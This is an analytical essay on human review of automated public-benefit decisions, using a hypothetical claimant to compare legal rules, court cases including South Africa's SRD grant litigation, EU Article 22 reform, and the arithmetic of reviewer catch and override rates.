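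Results may also depend on what the reviewer can add. Wilson and colleagues cite a survey of over a hundred studies in which combining people with AI worsened results where the AI outperformed the people, but improved them where it did not. An official who can request a payslip can get information that the program lacks, so review may help in a case like Ana's. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) recommends reserving case-by-case human approval for high-value decisions and vulnerable people, because reviewers with high volumes start to rubber-stamp decisions.

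Green gives reasons to expect only limited improvement. He cites Bainbridge's doubt about asking people to check a machine that outperforms them and adds that judging a prediction is harder than making one. Agencies also want consistency from the algorithm and flexibility from the reviewer, but they don't settle which should prevail when the two conflict.

Green argues that even if reviewers caught every error, they could not make an unjust system just, and their success might make the system harder to oppose. But his evidence that review requirements lend cover to bad systems is mainly individual cases. *Loomis* is among the clearest, because the court made its approval conditional on judges' discretion. Such cases do not show how many agencies would have abandoned a system if they could not have promised a human reviewer.

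The critics' tests can also conflict, so an agency could face criticism whether its override rate was low or high. Wagner treats rare disagreement with the machine as a sign of token review, while Green thinks an algorithm that needs frequent overrides should not be in use.

### Whether institutions would do better

Green demands evidence that human review works but offers no comparable evidence for institutional oversight. He gives precedents for the procedure but does not show that it reduced wrong decisions, and he acknowledges that robust public participation remains an open challenge. Councillors may defer to a developer's report much as Jonas defers to his screen. *Governing Well in the Algorithmic Age* (2026) similarly argues that an institution whose structure does not suit the task can fail to oversee even a well-designed system that it fully understands.

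This happened in Britain in 2020, when the exams regulator, Ofqual, used an algorithm to standardise school grades. About 40% of students received lower grades than their teachers had predicted. According to the EDPS, Ofqual had an external advisory group, but it had no power to change how the algorithm was used. When the Royal Statistical Society offered to help review the algorithm, Ofqual responded with non-disclosure agreements and limited engagement.

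The Dutch city already had parts of what Green proposes. It had a written assessment of Avola, and its aldermen relied on such assessments when deciding whether to approve a system. But this one contained no error rate, and the city lacked the capacity to involve residents or civil society organisations in it. The public register recorded only that an assessment had taken place. The case shows that an agency can complete a written justification without producing the evidence that would make it useful. It does not show that Green's scheme fails, because the scheme would require much more, including public approval and tests of how caseworkers use the tool.

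Institutional reviewers still have advantages over Jonas, because they can take months, study thousands of claims together and reject the whole system. But they will not see Ana's payslip, so even an office that approved its program carefully may need someone to look at individual claims.

European regulators accept much of the criticism. The EDPS conceded in 2025 that adding a person does not ensure better outcomes and should not be a way to deflect accountability. Its *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)*, published in May 2026, warns that oversight is neither a "silver bullet" nor a substitute for sound design. Like Green, the EDPS thinks that a system needing frequent intervention should not go into service until its developers have fixed it. It wants failures to lead to "systemic reviews, not scapegoating", and staff to be able to halt the whole system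 without fear of reprisal. The EDPS sees the failures of human review as a reason to improve it and combine it with other safeguards.

Levitina (2024), in *Humans in automated decision-making under the GDPR and AI Act*, takes a position between the two. She would keep human oversight, but notes that the GDPR sets no quality requirements for the human part of a decision. She wants organisations to assess their reviewers' competence and performance continuously, as part of their existing data protection impact assessments.

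The EDPS and Green still differ on who should examine the evidence, and when. The EDPS wrote its checklist for EU institutions to assess themselves, and says it is not a formal compliance tool. An office that followed the checklist could launch a program like the one in Ana's case and discover only later, from its own figures, that reviewers were missing outdated incomes. Under Green's scheme, the office would have to test its reviewers, publish the results and get approval before using the program to refuse anyone.

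## The case for banning fully automated decisions

Many people who want to ban fully automated decisions would object to a program that refused Ana by itself even if its figures were right. Regulators and their critics, by contrast, mostly argue about how often systems make errors and whether officials catch them.

Very few of them want an absolute ban, which would allow no exceptions. Most support a ban in principle, which allows listed exceptions, or a ban that covers only certain systems or decisions.

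### Five kinds of ban

Italian judges have come close to an absolute ban. In 2018 the regional administrative court for Lazio heard complaints from teachers whom the education ministry had assigned by algorithm to posts far from home. The court held that computer procedures, even perfect ones, could never fully replace an official's inquiry and judgement.

The Council of State, Italy's highest administrative court, soon softened this position. In April 2019 it welcomed automation for standardised, high-volume procedures that involve no discretion. It still ruled for the teachers before it, because nobody could tell them how the algorithm had reached its results. That December, in another dispute over teachers' posts, it held that the process must include a person who can check, confirm or refute the automated result. The court drew this principle from Article 22 but did not repeat the article's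 exceptions. It also saw no reason to keep algorithms out of discretionary decisions.

The principle leaves open how much the person must do in each case. A ministry might claim to have met the requirement if an official could refute any of 10,000 assignments but looks at only 50. Italy's AI law of September 2025 is stricter, letting public bodies use AI only to support their decisions and making a person solely responsible for each one. But a fixed-rule program like the one in Ana's case may not count as AI, so even this law could still allow some fully automated refusals.

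Article 22 of the GDPR is the best-known ban in principle. It exempts decisions authorised by law, so a parliament can lift the ban for one benefit at a time. Some countries that use this exception, such as Germany and Finland, limit it further by largely confining full automation to bound decisions, in which the law leaves no discretion.

France used to ban a narrow class of automated decisions without exception, and now limits the use of learned models instead. Its 1978 data protection law forbade any decision that judged a person's conduct solely from an automated profile. In 2018, parliament allowed agencies to fully automate individual decisions under certain conditions, and a group of senators challenged the change before the Constitutional Council.

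The Council upheld the law but ruled that an agency must control its algorithm well enough to explain to the person, in detail and in terms they understand, how it handled their case. An agency therefore may not rely solely on an algorithm that can revise its own rules without the agency's control and approval. The algorithm also may not use sensitive data, and a human must decide any appeal to the agency. If secrecy rules prevent the agency from disclosing how the algorithm works, the algorithm may not decide alone.

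This limit covers fewer systems than a ban on machine learning would. It clearly covers a model that keeps retraining itself on new cases, but a model that developers trained once and the agency then tested and froze does not revise its own rules. The agency would still have to explain each result in detail, which may rule out more complex models.

Canada's federal government limits automated decisions according to how serious their effects are. Under its 2019 Directive on Automated Decision-Making, a department fills in a questionnaire about its system and receives an impact level from I to IV. Level I decisions have minor, brief and reversible effects, while level IV decisions have very serious and irreversible ones. The system may decide alone at levels I and II, but a person must make the final decision at levels III and IV.

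A department scores its own system and can lower the score by taking precautions. Suppose a system gets 55% of the maximum impact score, which puts it in level III, the level that starts just above 50%. If the department has also earned at least 80% of the points available for precautions, such as consulting experts and checking its data, the questionnaire takes 15% off the impact score. The system falls to level II, and a person no longer has to make the decision. The precautions may well prevent some errors, but a wrong refusal is still just as serious for the person who receives it.

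New York State's legislature passed a stricter rule in 2024. It barred state agencies from using automated systems for public assistance, or for anything else that materially affected people's rights or welfare, unless a law authorised the system and people kept meaningfully reviewing it. The governor signed the bill in December, but an amending act in early 2025 reduced the law largely to requirements for an inventory of the state's AI systems and disclosure of the tools that agencies use in employment decisions. New York therefore offers little evidence about how such a ban would work.

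The mildest proposal is to ban only automated refusals. Agencies often adopt this rule themselves, as Norway's immigration directorate did by automating only approvals. Canada's immigration department uses a model to approve some visitor visa applicants' eligibility, but only an officer can refuse an application. California has a similar law for health insurers. Since 2025, a doctor or other qualified professional must make any decision to refuse or reduce treatment as medically unnecessary.

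The reasoning is that people rarely suffer from getting what they asked for. But many benefit decisions fall between a full grant and a full refusal. If Ana is entitled to €300 a month and the program awards her €120, the ban protects her only if it treats the award as a partial refusal. An approval can also harm someone else, such as the neighbour of a building site, or leave the recipient owing money if the agency later finds that it paid too much.

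Applied to Ana's claim, with the wrong income of €1,400 in the file, the five bans have different results:

| Type of ban | Example | Could the program refuse Ana by itself? |
|---|---|---|
| Absolute | Lazio court, 2018 | No |
| In principle | Article 22 of the GDPR | Yes, if a statute allows it and provides safeguards |
| Learned models only | French Constitutional Council, 2018 | Yes, because the program follows fixed rules |
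| High-impact decisions | Canada's directive | Only if the system is at level I or II |
| Refusals only | Canadian visitor visas | No |

A ban on learned models would not have helped Ana, although most public concern is about such models. Her problem is an outdated register, and a simple program can apply an outdated figure as easily as a learned model can.

### Dignity and the individual case

According to the dignity argument, a public authority wrongs people when it lets a machine decide their cases, whatever the result. In German constitutional law, the state must not treat a person as a mere object. The Federal Constitutional Court applied this idea to official records in 1969, when it held that the state may not register and catalogue someone's whole personality as if they were a thing. In 1990, the European Commission proposed the EU's first rule on automated decisions for a related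 reason. It worried that institutions would judge people by their "data shadow", and that people would lose the ability to influence decisions about themselves.

The argument explains why using a model to predict whether Ana will cheat seems worse than using a program to check her income against a limit. The prediction amounts to a judgment about what kind of person she is, while the income check gives the same result for everyone with her income. A program that correctly calculates a tax refund does not seem to degrade anyone.

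Officials can treat people as objects too. Jonas spends one minute on Ana's refusal and never speaks to her. Some claimants may find an online form less humiliating than explaining their poverty to a stranger.

Dignity supports a ban without exceptions only if people cannot waive its protection. If the protection is Ana's right, she could choose the program because it pays sooner, and Article 22's exception for explicit consent makes sense. If dignity limits the state regardless of what Ana wants, neither her consent nor a statute can justify the decision. But then the ban would also have to cover tax refunds, unless its supporters can explain why some automated decisions leave dignity intact. That explanation would justify banning only the other decisions.

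A second argument is that general rules don't fit every case. Aristotle thought that laws have to be general, and that a good judge corrects them when this leads to a wrong result. Reuben Binns, who studies the ethics and law of computing, applied a similar idea to algorithms in *Human Judgment in Algorithmic Loops* (2020). An algorithm treats people alike if they have the same inputs. Developers can add more inputs, but the algorithm still treats each person as a member of a group, though a smaller one. A person who looks at the case may notice something relevant that no one thought to include.

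Suppose Ana really earned €1,250, €50 above the limit, and spent €200 a month on medicine for her mother. If the law allows payments in cases of hardship, an official can take the medicine into account even if the form has no box for it. If the law sets only an income limit, the official must refuse her, just as the program would. The argument for keeping people involved is therefore strong for discretionary decisions and much weaker for bound ones.

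The two are not always easy to separate. If Ana's sister sends her €300, someone may have to judge whether the money is income or a loan before anyone can apply the limit. Software also cannot easily pick out the unusual cases for a person to handle, because it may lack the fact that makes a case unusual.

Individual treatment can also make decisions less consistent. Two caseworkers might weigh the same medicine bill differently, so one family gets help and another in the same position does not. Supporters of a ban have to show that flexibility justifies this inconsistency. That seems plausible in hardship cases, because the law asks for judgement where lawmakers could not write a good rule.

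### Who answers and who holds the power

Supporters of a ban also argue that someone must be able to answer for a decision, and nobody can discipline a program or cross-examine it about its reasons. In its December 2019 ruling, the Italian Council of State said that an automated decision must be attributable to the authority with the legal power to make it, and that this authority must be able to check whether the algorithm's result is logical and lawful.

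However, an authority usually remains legally responsible for what its software does, whether or not an official signed the result. Adding a signature may even make accountability worse if, as Elish and Green warn, the blame then falls on front-line staff like Jonas. Requiring a named senior official to answer for each system would put responsibility closer to the people who chose that system.

Accountability is a better argument for the French limit. An agency that cannot explain why a model refused someone cannot properly answer for the refusal, even if a caseworker signed it. If an agency can explain every result and correct the system, accountability gives little reason to ban full automation.

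The fourth argument is that when a statute gives a power to an official, such as the tax commissioner's power to cancel interest on a debt, the agency cannot simply hand that power to a program. A 2018 Australian case, *Pintarich v Deputy Commissioner of Taxation*, raised a similar issue. The tax office had sent Pintarich a computer-generated letter that appeared to accept a lump sum in full settlement, including interest. He paid it, and the office later demanded more interest. Two of the three judges held that the office had never decided to cancel the interest, because a decision requires a mental process and no official had gone through one. The third judge thought the law should adapt to how agencies now use machines.

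The majority's view protected the tax office and left Pintarich owing money that the letter seemed to have waived. If only a person can make a valid decision, automated decisions against people may be invalid, but agencies may also be able to back out of automated decisions in people's favour. Lawmakers who adopt this principle would need to protect people who reasonably relied on what the agency sent them.

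Danielle Citron, an American legal scholar, describes another problem of legal power in *Technological Due Process* (2008). Programmers who translate a law into code can change the law by mistake, without the public procedures that a new rule requires. In Colorado, programmers put more than 900 incorrect rules into the state's benefits system between 2004 and 2007. Some of these rules applied income limits that the law did not contain, which denied public health insurance to patients with breast or cervical cancer.

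Citron would have agencies keep people in charge of decisions that need discretion, test their software, and open it to outside inspection, rather than stop automating. A ban on full automation might not have prevented Colorado's errors, because a caseworker who relied on the system could have applied the same wrong rules.

A parliament can also answer the basic legality objection by passing a law that lets software decide. French senators argued in 2018 that agencies would be giving up their powers to algorithms. The Constitutional Council disagreed, because the law allowed an algorithm to apply only rules and criteria that the agency had set in advance. The legality argument therefore supports a ban only until a statute authorizes automated decisions. Of the four arguments, only dignity could support a ban on every fully automated decision, and only if people cannot waive their right to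 it.

### The dispute over Article 22

On 19 November 2025 the European Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package of changes to the GDPR and other digital laws. Article 22 of the GDPR currently gives people a right not to be subject to fully automated decisions. According to the law firm Addleshaw Goddard, the proposal would change the article to set out when organisations may take such decisions. It would also make clear that an organisation can treat automation as "necessary" for a contract even if a person could have made the decision.

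The second change matters mainly to businesses that make contracts with people, such as banks and insurers. The first would also have had limited effects on public bodies, because the Commission kept the existing exceptions, including authorisation by law. Allowing software to decide "only where" an exception applies forbids the same decisions as banning it from deciding unless one applies.

The wording could still matter in doubtful cases, because courts tend to read exceptions to a prohibition narrowly. If the article began with what organisations may do, an agency could more easily argue that a vaguely worded statute authorised its program. AK Europa's *Digitaler Omnibus* (2026), a paper from the Brussels office of Austria's Chamber of Labour, objected that the Commission was abandoning the general ban and making automated decisions easier.

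The EDPS and the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the national data protection authorities, replied in a joint opinion on 11 February 2026. According to Addleshaw Goddard, they wanted to retain the prohibition in principle, with some limited exceptions and clarifications, and asked for a clearer rule on contracts. Their press release, the EDPB's *Digital Omnibus*, lists the changes to Article 22 among those that need "fine-tuning". They most strongly criticised the Commission's plan to narrow the definition of personal data.

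The Council of the EU, which represents the member states' governments, then moved away from the proposal. Its presidency circulated a first compromise draft on 20 February. The digital rights network EDRi welcomed the draft because it appeared to drop the change to the structure of Article 22 (*Assessment of the first draft*, 2026). In a separate article, *The Digital Omnibus*, EDRi took this as a sign that policymakers were listening to civil society, academics and regulators.

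Supporters of more automation were disappointed by the Council's second compromise. *Digitaler Omnibus DSGVO* (2026), an April letter in the German parliament's lobby register, described it as practically the same as the current Article 22 and a missed chance to make the rules on fully automated decisions fit for the future. The letter also raised the concern that organisations might still have to consider whether a human process would work equally well.

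By June the Council of the EU had a draft negotiating position, *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026). It restores the "right not to be subject" to such decisions and keeps the three existing exceptions, but it also accepts some of what the Commission wanted. Its preamble says that an organisation may automate a decision needed for a contract even if a person could also take it. It adds that if several automated methods are equally effective, the organisation should choose the least intrusive one.

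EU ambassadors discussed a later compromise on 7 October without adopting it, and agreed the Council's position on 21 October. *EU Council agrees 4-month cookie re-ask wait for Digital Omnibus talks* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the revisions between those meetings strengthened protection for trade secrets and added a report on how the GDPR's obligations affect small companies. *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance* (White) covers the main changes to the GDPR without mentioning automated decisions. The June wording on Article 22 therefore probably survived, although neither article confirms this.

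The European Parliament has not yet adopted a position. In late June, its civil liberties and industry committees published a joint draft report that largely keeps the safeguards on automated decisions from an earlier civil liberties draft, according to MLex's *Data intermediation, Data Act expanded in EU lawmakers' Digital Omnibus draft report* (2026). The report could still change, since the file has drawn more than 1,000 amendments. Parliament is expected to agree its position in February 2027, according to Rudl's *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* (2026), and can negotiate a final text with the Council only after that.

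Neither the Commission's proposal nor the Council's June draft would make Article 22 an absolute ban. Under either text, national parliaments could still pass laws allowing a program to refuse claims like Ana's.

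## The case for allowing full automation, with human review on request

Supporters of full automation want parliaments to pass such laws for many more decisions. They argue that an official often does not need to check a decision before it is sent, as long as anyone who disagrees with it can have a person review it. The program would send Ana's refusal at once, and an official would open her file only if she objected.

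### How well officials decide

The argument starts with the flaws in human decisions. *Assessing Automated Administration* (Coglianese and Lai, 2022) notes that people get tired, forget things, favour information that fits what they already believe, and are influenced by race and gender in their judgments. American judges' sentences vary with the defendant's race, and officials differ markedly in how they decide disability benefit claims. TRAC, a research centre at Syracuse University, examined one social security office in 2011. Among its 15 busiest judges, the strictest granted fewer than 10% of claims and the most generous more than 90%. Differences between the claimants could explain part of that gap, but hardly all of it.

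*Algorithm v. Algorithm* (Coglianese and Lai, 2022) describes the choice between officials and software as one between human and digital algorithms, neither of which is perfect. Critics of automation often compare software with an ideal official who reads everything and has no prejudices. An agency should instead ask whether people or software would do a particular task better, and automate only if it can show an improvement on what it does now.

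The comparison should also include delay. Suppose 7,000 of 10,000 applicants are plainly entitled to a benefit, and officials need six weeks to reach each file. A program could pay those 7,000 people the same day and leave the officials more time for the rest. This is an argument for automating approvals, though, and an office could do that while still having a person check every refusal.

Some of Coglianese and Lai's most impressive figures concern predictions. In one study they cite, researchers estimated that an algorithm deciding on bail could have reduced jailing by up to 42% without any increase in crime. That algorithm was a learned model that forecasts behaviour, so the estimate has little bearing on an income test like Ana's.

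Coglianese and Lai also expect software to be more consistent and easier to correct. If an office finds a wrong rule in its program, it can change the rule once instead of retraining hundreds of caseworkers. But consistency also means that everyone in the same position suffers the same error. If a caseworker misreads one file in 20, the mistakes fall on all sorts of people, whereas a program that relies on an outdated register wrongly refuses the people who have just lost income. An office comparing software with caseworkers should look at who bears the errors as well as how many there are.

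Even good results may not persuade the public to accept automated decisions. *An Anatomy of Algorithm Aversion* (Sunstein and Gaffe, 2024) examines the tendency: people often prefer human decision-makers even though algorithms generally outperform them. Supporters of automation can argue that some of the opposition rests on a mistake about performance, but that argument doesn't answer someone who knows the program is more accurate and still wants a person to listen.

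### Moving people to design, audit and appeal

Under this approach, people would still do a lot of the work by checking the program's rules before launch, auditing samples of its decisions and hearing objections.

Supporters think this arrangement answers the main objections to automation. One objection is that nobody controls or answers for the decision. Supporters reply that the authority stays responsible and must give reasons that connect the facts to the law, as it would if Jonas had decided. No court asks what happened in Jonas's brain, so supporters see no need for a full account of the program's mathematics either.

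This works well for a program with fixed rules. If the office writes "Your income is €1,400 according to the tax register, and the limit is €1,200", Ana knows exactly what to dispute. It works less well for a learned model, because the office could give plausible legal reasons for the model's result without knowing whether they influenced it.

Some supporters argue that dignity requires a human to hear people out, but not to make the decision. They would let the program decide and guarantee people a conversation with an official who listens and can explain the decision. If the official had to decide as well, they argue, people would have to accept all the faults of human decisions to get the one thing humans do better, which is listening.

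A third objection is that flawed data affects every decision based on it. One proposed safeguard is to have a caseworker and a program each draft a decision on the same case. A senior official then chooses the better draft without knowing who wrote it, and the program learns from the official's choices. This could reveal where the program has fallen behind current practice, but it would not help Ana if both drafts relied on the same register. Unless the office uses it only on a sample of cases, the safeguard also keeps a person in every decision, so it supports automated drafting more than full automation.

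### What four countries allow

In Germany, section 35a of the Administrative Procedure Act allows full automation only if a legal provision permits it for that type of decision and the authority has neither discretion nor a "margin of appreciation", meaning room for its own assessment that courts review only to a limited extent. *Germany* (Fraenkel-Haeberle and Langer, 2026) found few practical examples, namely broadcasting fee notices and vehicle registration.

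Tax and social benefits have their own, more permissive codes, which allow full automation unless there is a reason for an official to handle the individual case. A benefit claim like Ana's would normally come under the social code.

Taxpayers can ask for human review before the decision by filling in a special section of the tax return. Officials also check returns that a risk management system flags as unusual, and others chosen at random. In other procedures, the authority must consider relevant facts that a person supplies and the program would miss. If Ana wrote on her form that her employer had cut her hours, the office could not lawfully ignore it. But the law does not specify how she can get an official to read what she wrote.

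Bavaria's 2022 digital law drops both of section 35a's conditions. It requires authorities to check their algorithms regularly for appropriateness, objectivity and cost-effectiveness. They must also offer advice and hearings by non-digital means and make the contact details easy to find. This comes close to the right to a conversation that some supporters propose.

According to Fraenkel-Haeberle and Langer, scholars tend to think that a decision automated without the required legal basis is unlawful but not automatically void. In that case it remains in force until someone challenges it, so enforcement of even the rule on what may be automated depends partly on people objecting.

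Since May 2023, Finland's Administrative Procedure Act has allowed an authority to automate a decision if it has concluded beforehand that nothing in the decision requires case-by-case judgement, or if an official has already assessed the points that do. The program must follow rules that people drew up in advance from the law, which excludes models that learn their own criteria. Before launch, the authority must document and test the system and formally decide to adopt it.

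The notice must tell recipients that the decision was automated. They must also be able to have a human reconsider it free of charge, unless the decision grants everything they asked for and affects nobody else. Ana's income test could qualify for automation in Finland, and she would be able to have an official reconsider the refusal.

Estonia has authorised automation through separate statutes for each field. Its Taxation Act lets the tax authority issue decisions without an official's direct involvement, and the unemployment insurance fund has a similar power. Agencies exchange records through a shared system called X-Road, which saves many people from supplying the same information twice. Since 2019 the Social Insurance Board has used such records to offer parents family benefits after a birth, before they apply.

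Someone who disagrees with an Estonian decision can generally file a challenge with the administration within 30 days or go to an administrative court. Article 22 of the GDPR also entitles them to human intervention. Offering benefits unasked protects people who would never have applied, and review on request cannot protect them. But linked records spread errors. If one agency has an outdated income figure for Ana, every agency that consults its register will get the same wrong figure.

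Articles 22A to 22D of the UK GDPR, in force since 5 February 2026, are the most permissive of these general rules. They do not limit automation to bound decisions. An organisation may fully automate a significant decision unless it uses sensitive data or relies on "recognised legitimate interests" as its legal ground for processing. If it uses sensitive data, it needs the person's explicit consent. Without that consent, there must be a substantial public interest, and the decision must be either necessary for a contract or required or authorised by law. Decisions about disability benefits would usually have to meet these stricter conditions, while a simple income test might not.

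The organisation must tell people about such decisions and let them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the result. Ministers can also make regulations on what counts as meaningful human involvement.

These are data protection rules, so a public body still needs the legal power to let a program decide. For many British benefits, the Social Security Act 1998 has long provided that power by allowing a computer to make the minister's decisions if an officer is responsible for operating it.

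### Are Ana and Bruno a couple?

The German and Finnish rules depend on being able to tell which decisions involve judgement. This can be hard to tell even in a bound decision, as with the money from Ana's sister.

Suppose Ana has an income of €900 and shares a flat with Bruno, who earns €1,600. A single person qualifies for the benefit with an income below €1,200, and a couple with a joint income below €1,900. If Ana and Bruno are flatmates, only her income counts and the office must pay. If they are a couple, their joint income is €2,500 and the office must refuse. The office has no discretion over the outcome in either case, but someone has to decide whether Ana and Bruno are a couple.

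German law on basic support for jobseekers shows how difficult this is. It counts two people as partners if they share a household in a way that makes it reasonable to assume that each is willing to take responsibility for the other. No register records this willingness, so the law presumes it in some situations, for example if the two have lived together for more than a year, have a child together or can draw on each other's money.

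A program can check whether two people have had the same address for a year. But if it treated all such pairs as couples, it would include many flatmates. They might then have to prove that they are not in a relationship, perhaps by describing their private lives to an official. The programmer who chose the address test would in effect have decided a question that the law leaves to case-by-case assessment.

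Fraenkel-Haeberle and Langer describe the same difficulty with "prevailing public interest". Courts can fully review how an authority applies that phrase, so a decision that depends on it can be a bound decision. But the phrase is too vague for software to apply. Some scholars would therefore keep such decisions out of section 35a, although the provision's history does not support that reading.

Finland's law offers a practical solution in which an official decides whether Ana and Bruno are a couple and the program then applies the right income limit. The form could ask every applicant whether they live with another adult, and only the applications that answer yes would go to an official. The office would save less time, but the program would no longer decide the question that requires judgement.

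### South Africa's Social Relief of Distress grant

South Africa has tried full automation with review on request in its Social Relief of Distress grant, which it introduced in May 2020 for adults who had lost their livelihoods in the pandemic. Roughly eight million people receive the grant, which is now R370 (about $23) a month. According to Wits University's *Governments shouldn’t rely on AI to decide who gets a social grant* (2026), it was the country's first large-scale social grant to be fully digital.

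Applicants filled in an online form about their means. The social security agency, SASSA, then compared their details with government databases of tax, unemployment insurance, student aid and population records. It also checked with their banks how much money they had received that month. If the deposits exceeded R624, the system refused the application. If the bank check and the databases disagreed, the bank check prevailed.

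The bank check involved a hidden judgement much like the one about Ana and Bruno. The regulations excluded people with enough "income or financial support", but the system counted every deposit. A woman who received R700 to pass on to her sister looked the same as one who had earned R700. To tell them apart, someone would have had to ask what the money was for.

Rejected applicants had 90 days to appeal online to a tribunal appointed by the minister, but the regulations barred them from submitting evidence or information that was not in their application. The online form accepted only what it asked for, so the woman could not have attached her sister's statement there either. According to allAfrica's *SRD Grant Battle Reaches Supreme Court of Appeal* (2026), the High Court found that the appeals process repeated the same faulty checks.

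The Institute for Economic Justice, a think tank, and #PayTheGrants, a campaign group, sued the government. The state's lawyers conceded in court that the appeal was too narrow. The Treasury still defended the bank check as the most reliable proof of people's means. It argued, in effect, for review on request, saying that a wider appeal could correct wrongful rejections.

Judge Twala rejected that defence on 23 January 2025 in the North Gauteng High Court's *Institute for Economic Justice and Another v Minister of Social Development* (2025). He agreed that a programme of this size needed protection against fraud and mistaken payments. But he thought the time between an application and an appeal would be too long for people in such need, even if appeals became wider in scope.

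The judge declared both the database checks and the bank check unconstitutional and invalid. The parties had accepted that the databases were unreliable because the government did not update them regularly. The bank check ignored why people had received money, and he concluded that the government kept using it to reduce the number of recipients and save money. He defined income as regular money from work, business or investments. Financial support counted only if a person received it regularly and had a legal right to it.

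He also opened the appeal to new evidence by deleting the word "not" from the regulation and ordered SASSA to accept applications at its offices as well as online. The judgment also covered the amount of the grant, the income limit and late payments.

The ruling did not ban automated decisions. Mark Gaffley, a legal scholar, thinks such systems are not inherently unlawful but need monitoring to ensure they comply with the constitution. His organisation, the Global Center on AI Governance, has joined the appeal as a friend of the court, an outsider whom judges allow to present arguments. His Wits University article, *Human rights implications of using algorithms for social grants* (2026), summarises the center's argument that automation without the necessary safeguards can be harmful and discriminatory.

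Judge Twala let the government appeal because of the case's "complexity and seriousness" (Damons, March 2025, *Treasury and SASSA granted leave to appeal ruling on SRD grant*). The Supreme Court of Appeal heard the case on 25 August 2026. The Treasury warned that expanding the grant could cost up to R139 billion a year, while the judges questioned whether online applications excluded people without phones or internet access (Damons, 2026, *Judges Grill Treasury On SRD Grant*). By 25 November, the court had not given judgment, and the wait was delaying the policy meant to replace the grant (Damons, 2026, *Decision on basic income support delayed until court ruling on SRD grant*).

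Applications fell from more than 15.8 million to about 8.1 million between March and April 2022, and approvals fell from 10.9 million to 5.6 million. These drops suggest large failures, but automation cannot explain them entirely, because in April the government both restricted applications to the online system and lowered the income limit from R595 to R350.

The groups that sued told the High Court that the system wrongly rejected about 35% of eligible people, or 4.5 million out of 13 million. That figure came from a 2021 report, which inferred it from discussions with officials and from unemployment data that was more than a year old. *SRD grant battle reaches Supreme Court of Appeal* (Roberts, 2026) reported that at the 2026 hearing the groups cited a database error rate of 33% and said that 99% of appeals failed. The 99% failure rate would be consistent with a tribunal that could not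 see the evidence it needed, but it does not show how many of those appeals should have succeeded.

Supporters of full automation can fairly reply that South Africa's appeal was a poor version of what they propose. It was a second pass through the same checks, which Finland would not count as human reconsideration. A proper audit before launch would also have found the outdated databases. But a better appeal would not have removed the judge's concern about delay, because someone who needs R370 for this month's food cannot make up for missed meals when the tribunal corrects the error.

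### How many people would ask

Review on request also corrects only the errors that people report. Judge Twala gave no figure for how many rejected applicants appealed, and the 99% covers only those who did. Without that figure, nobody can calculate what share of the wrongful rejections reached the tribunal.

In a hypothetical office, a program refuses 4,000 of 10,000 claims, and 500 of those refusals are wrong. If officials checked every refusal before it was issued and caught 60% of the errors, they would correct 300. At 15 minutes each, the checks would take 1,000 hours.

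If the office instead reviewed refusals only on request, and one in ten people asked regardless of whether their refusal was correct, officials would review 400 files in 100 hours. Fifty of those files would contain errors, and even reviewers who corrected 90% of them would correct 45. Compared with the earlier check, the office would save 900 hours but leave 255 more people wrongly refused. To correct as many errors, about two-thirds of the wrongly refused would have to ask for a review.

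The office could encourage more people to ask for a review. Its notice could state the income figure the office used and where it came from, then invite the person to reply with a recent payslip. The office could accept objections by telephone or at a counter as well as online. It could also have officials call a sample of people who did not object, and use the results to estimate how many errors it was missing.

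Delay is harder to solve. If an automated decision would cut a benefit that someone already receives, the office can keep paying until a person has reviewed the case. Ana is a new applicant, so she has no payments to continue. To protect her in the same way, the office would have to pay her provisionally while it checked her income, and it might never recover the money from some applicants who turned out not to qualify.

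## What experiments show about catching wrong decisions

Reviewers correct some wrong results but also change some right ones. Whether they reduce errors overall depends on how often the system is wrong, what share of its wrong results they correct, and what share of its right results they change.

Let e be the system's error rate, d the catch rate and f the false override rate. If overriding a wrong result always makes it right, the error rate after review is:

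e(1 − d) + (1 − e)f

Here e(1 − d) stands for the errors that reviewers miss, and (1 − e)f for the errors they introduce.

Suppose a program makes 100,000 decisions and gets 5% of them wrong. Reviewers correct 30% of the errors but also wrongly change 2% of the right decisions. They correct 1,500 of the 5,000 errors, which leaves 3,500, and introduce 1,900 new errors among the 95,000 right decisions. The office ends up with 5,400 wrong decisions, 400 more than without review.

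Review reduces errors only if ed > (1 − e)f, where e is the system's error rate, d is the reviewers' catch rate and f is their false override rate. The catch rate must therefore be more than (1 − e)/e times the false override rate. That means more than 4 times as high when the error rate is 20%, 19 times when it is 5% and 99 times when it is 1%. Reviewers who reduced errors when a system was new may therefore add errors once its developers have improved it, even if the reviewers work exactly as before.

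Put more simply, review reduces errors if more than half of the overrides are right. In the example, 1,500 of 3,400 overrides were right, or 44%. An office can measure this share by re-examining only the files that its reviewers changed, although that will not show how many errors they missed.

The formula gives every error the same weight. If all 100,000 decisions were refusals, the reviewers spared 1,500 people a wrongful refusal and granted a benefit to 1,900 who did not qualify. An office that considers a wrongful refusal three times as harmful as a mistaken grant could still think the review worthwhile. The formula also makes review look more effective than it is when the decision is an amount of money, because a reviewer can replace one wrong amount with another.

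### Agreement, accuracy and bias

Calculating d and f requires knowing which results were wrong. Some experiments instead measure how often people agree with the system, which is easier. *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making*, for example, reports a 2026 experiment on parole decisions.

*Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making* (2026) measures automation bias by how often participants agreed with the AI's recommendations, though it reports their accuracy separately. Agreement alone cannot show automation bias, since people may agree with advice because it is good. If the benefits program is right about 95% of claims, a perfect reviewer will agree with it 95% of the time, and one who accepts every decision without opening a file will agree 100% of the time.

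Researchers can show automation bias only if they give people wrong advice along with evidence that contradicts it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes two forms, in which people either overlook problems that a system fails to flag or act on its incorrect advice. Jonas would show the first if he assumed that Ana's income must be current because the matching program flagged nothing. He would show the second if he confirmed the refusal even with her payslip for €900 in front of him. If he has only the register and no reason to doubt it, he lacks information, and training him to distrust the program will help only if he can also ask for the payslip. The strength of automation bias appears to vary with the task, the interface and how accountable people are for their decisions, so no single figure applies to every office.

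Other experiments test whether advice makes decisions more discriminatory. HCAMag's *Human decisions in recruitment mirror AI bias* describes one from the University of Washington. Participants chose three of five job candidates to interview, first without advice and then with neutral, moderately biased or severely biased AI suggestions. Four of the candidates had equal credentials, so there was no right choice among them. This design can show that people adopt an AI's racial bias, but not how often they catch wrong decisions.

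### Predicting who will break the terms of release

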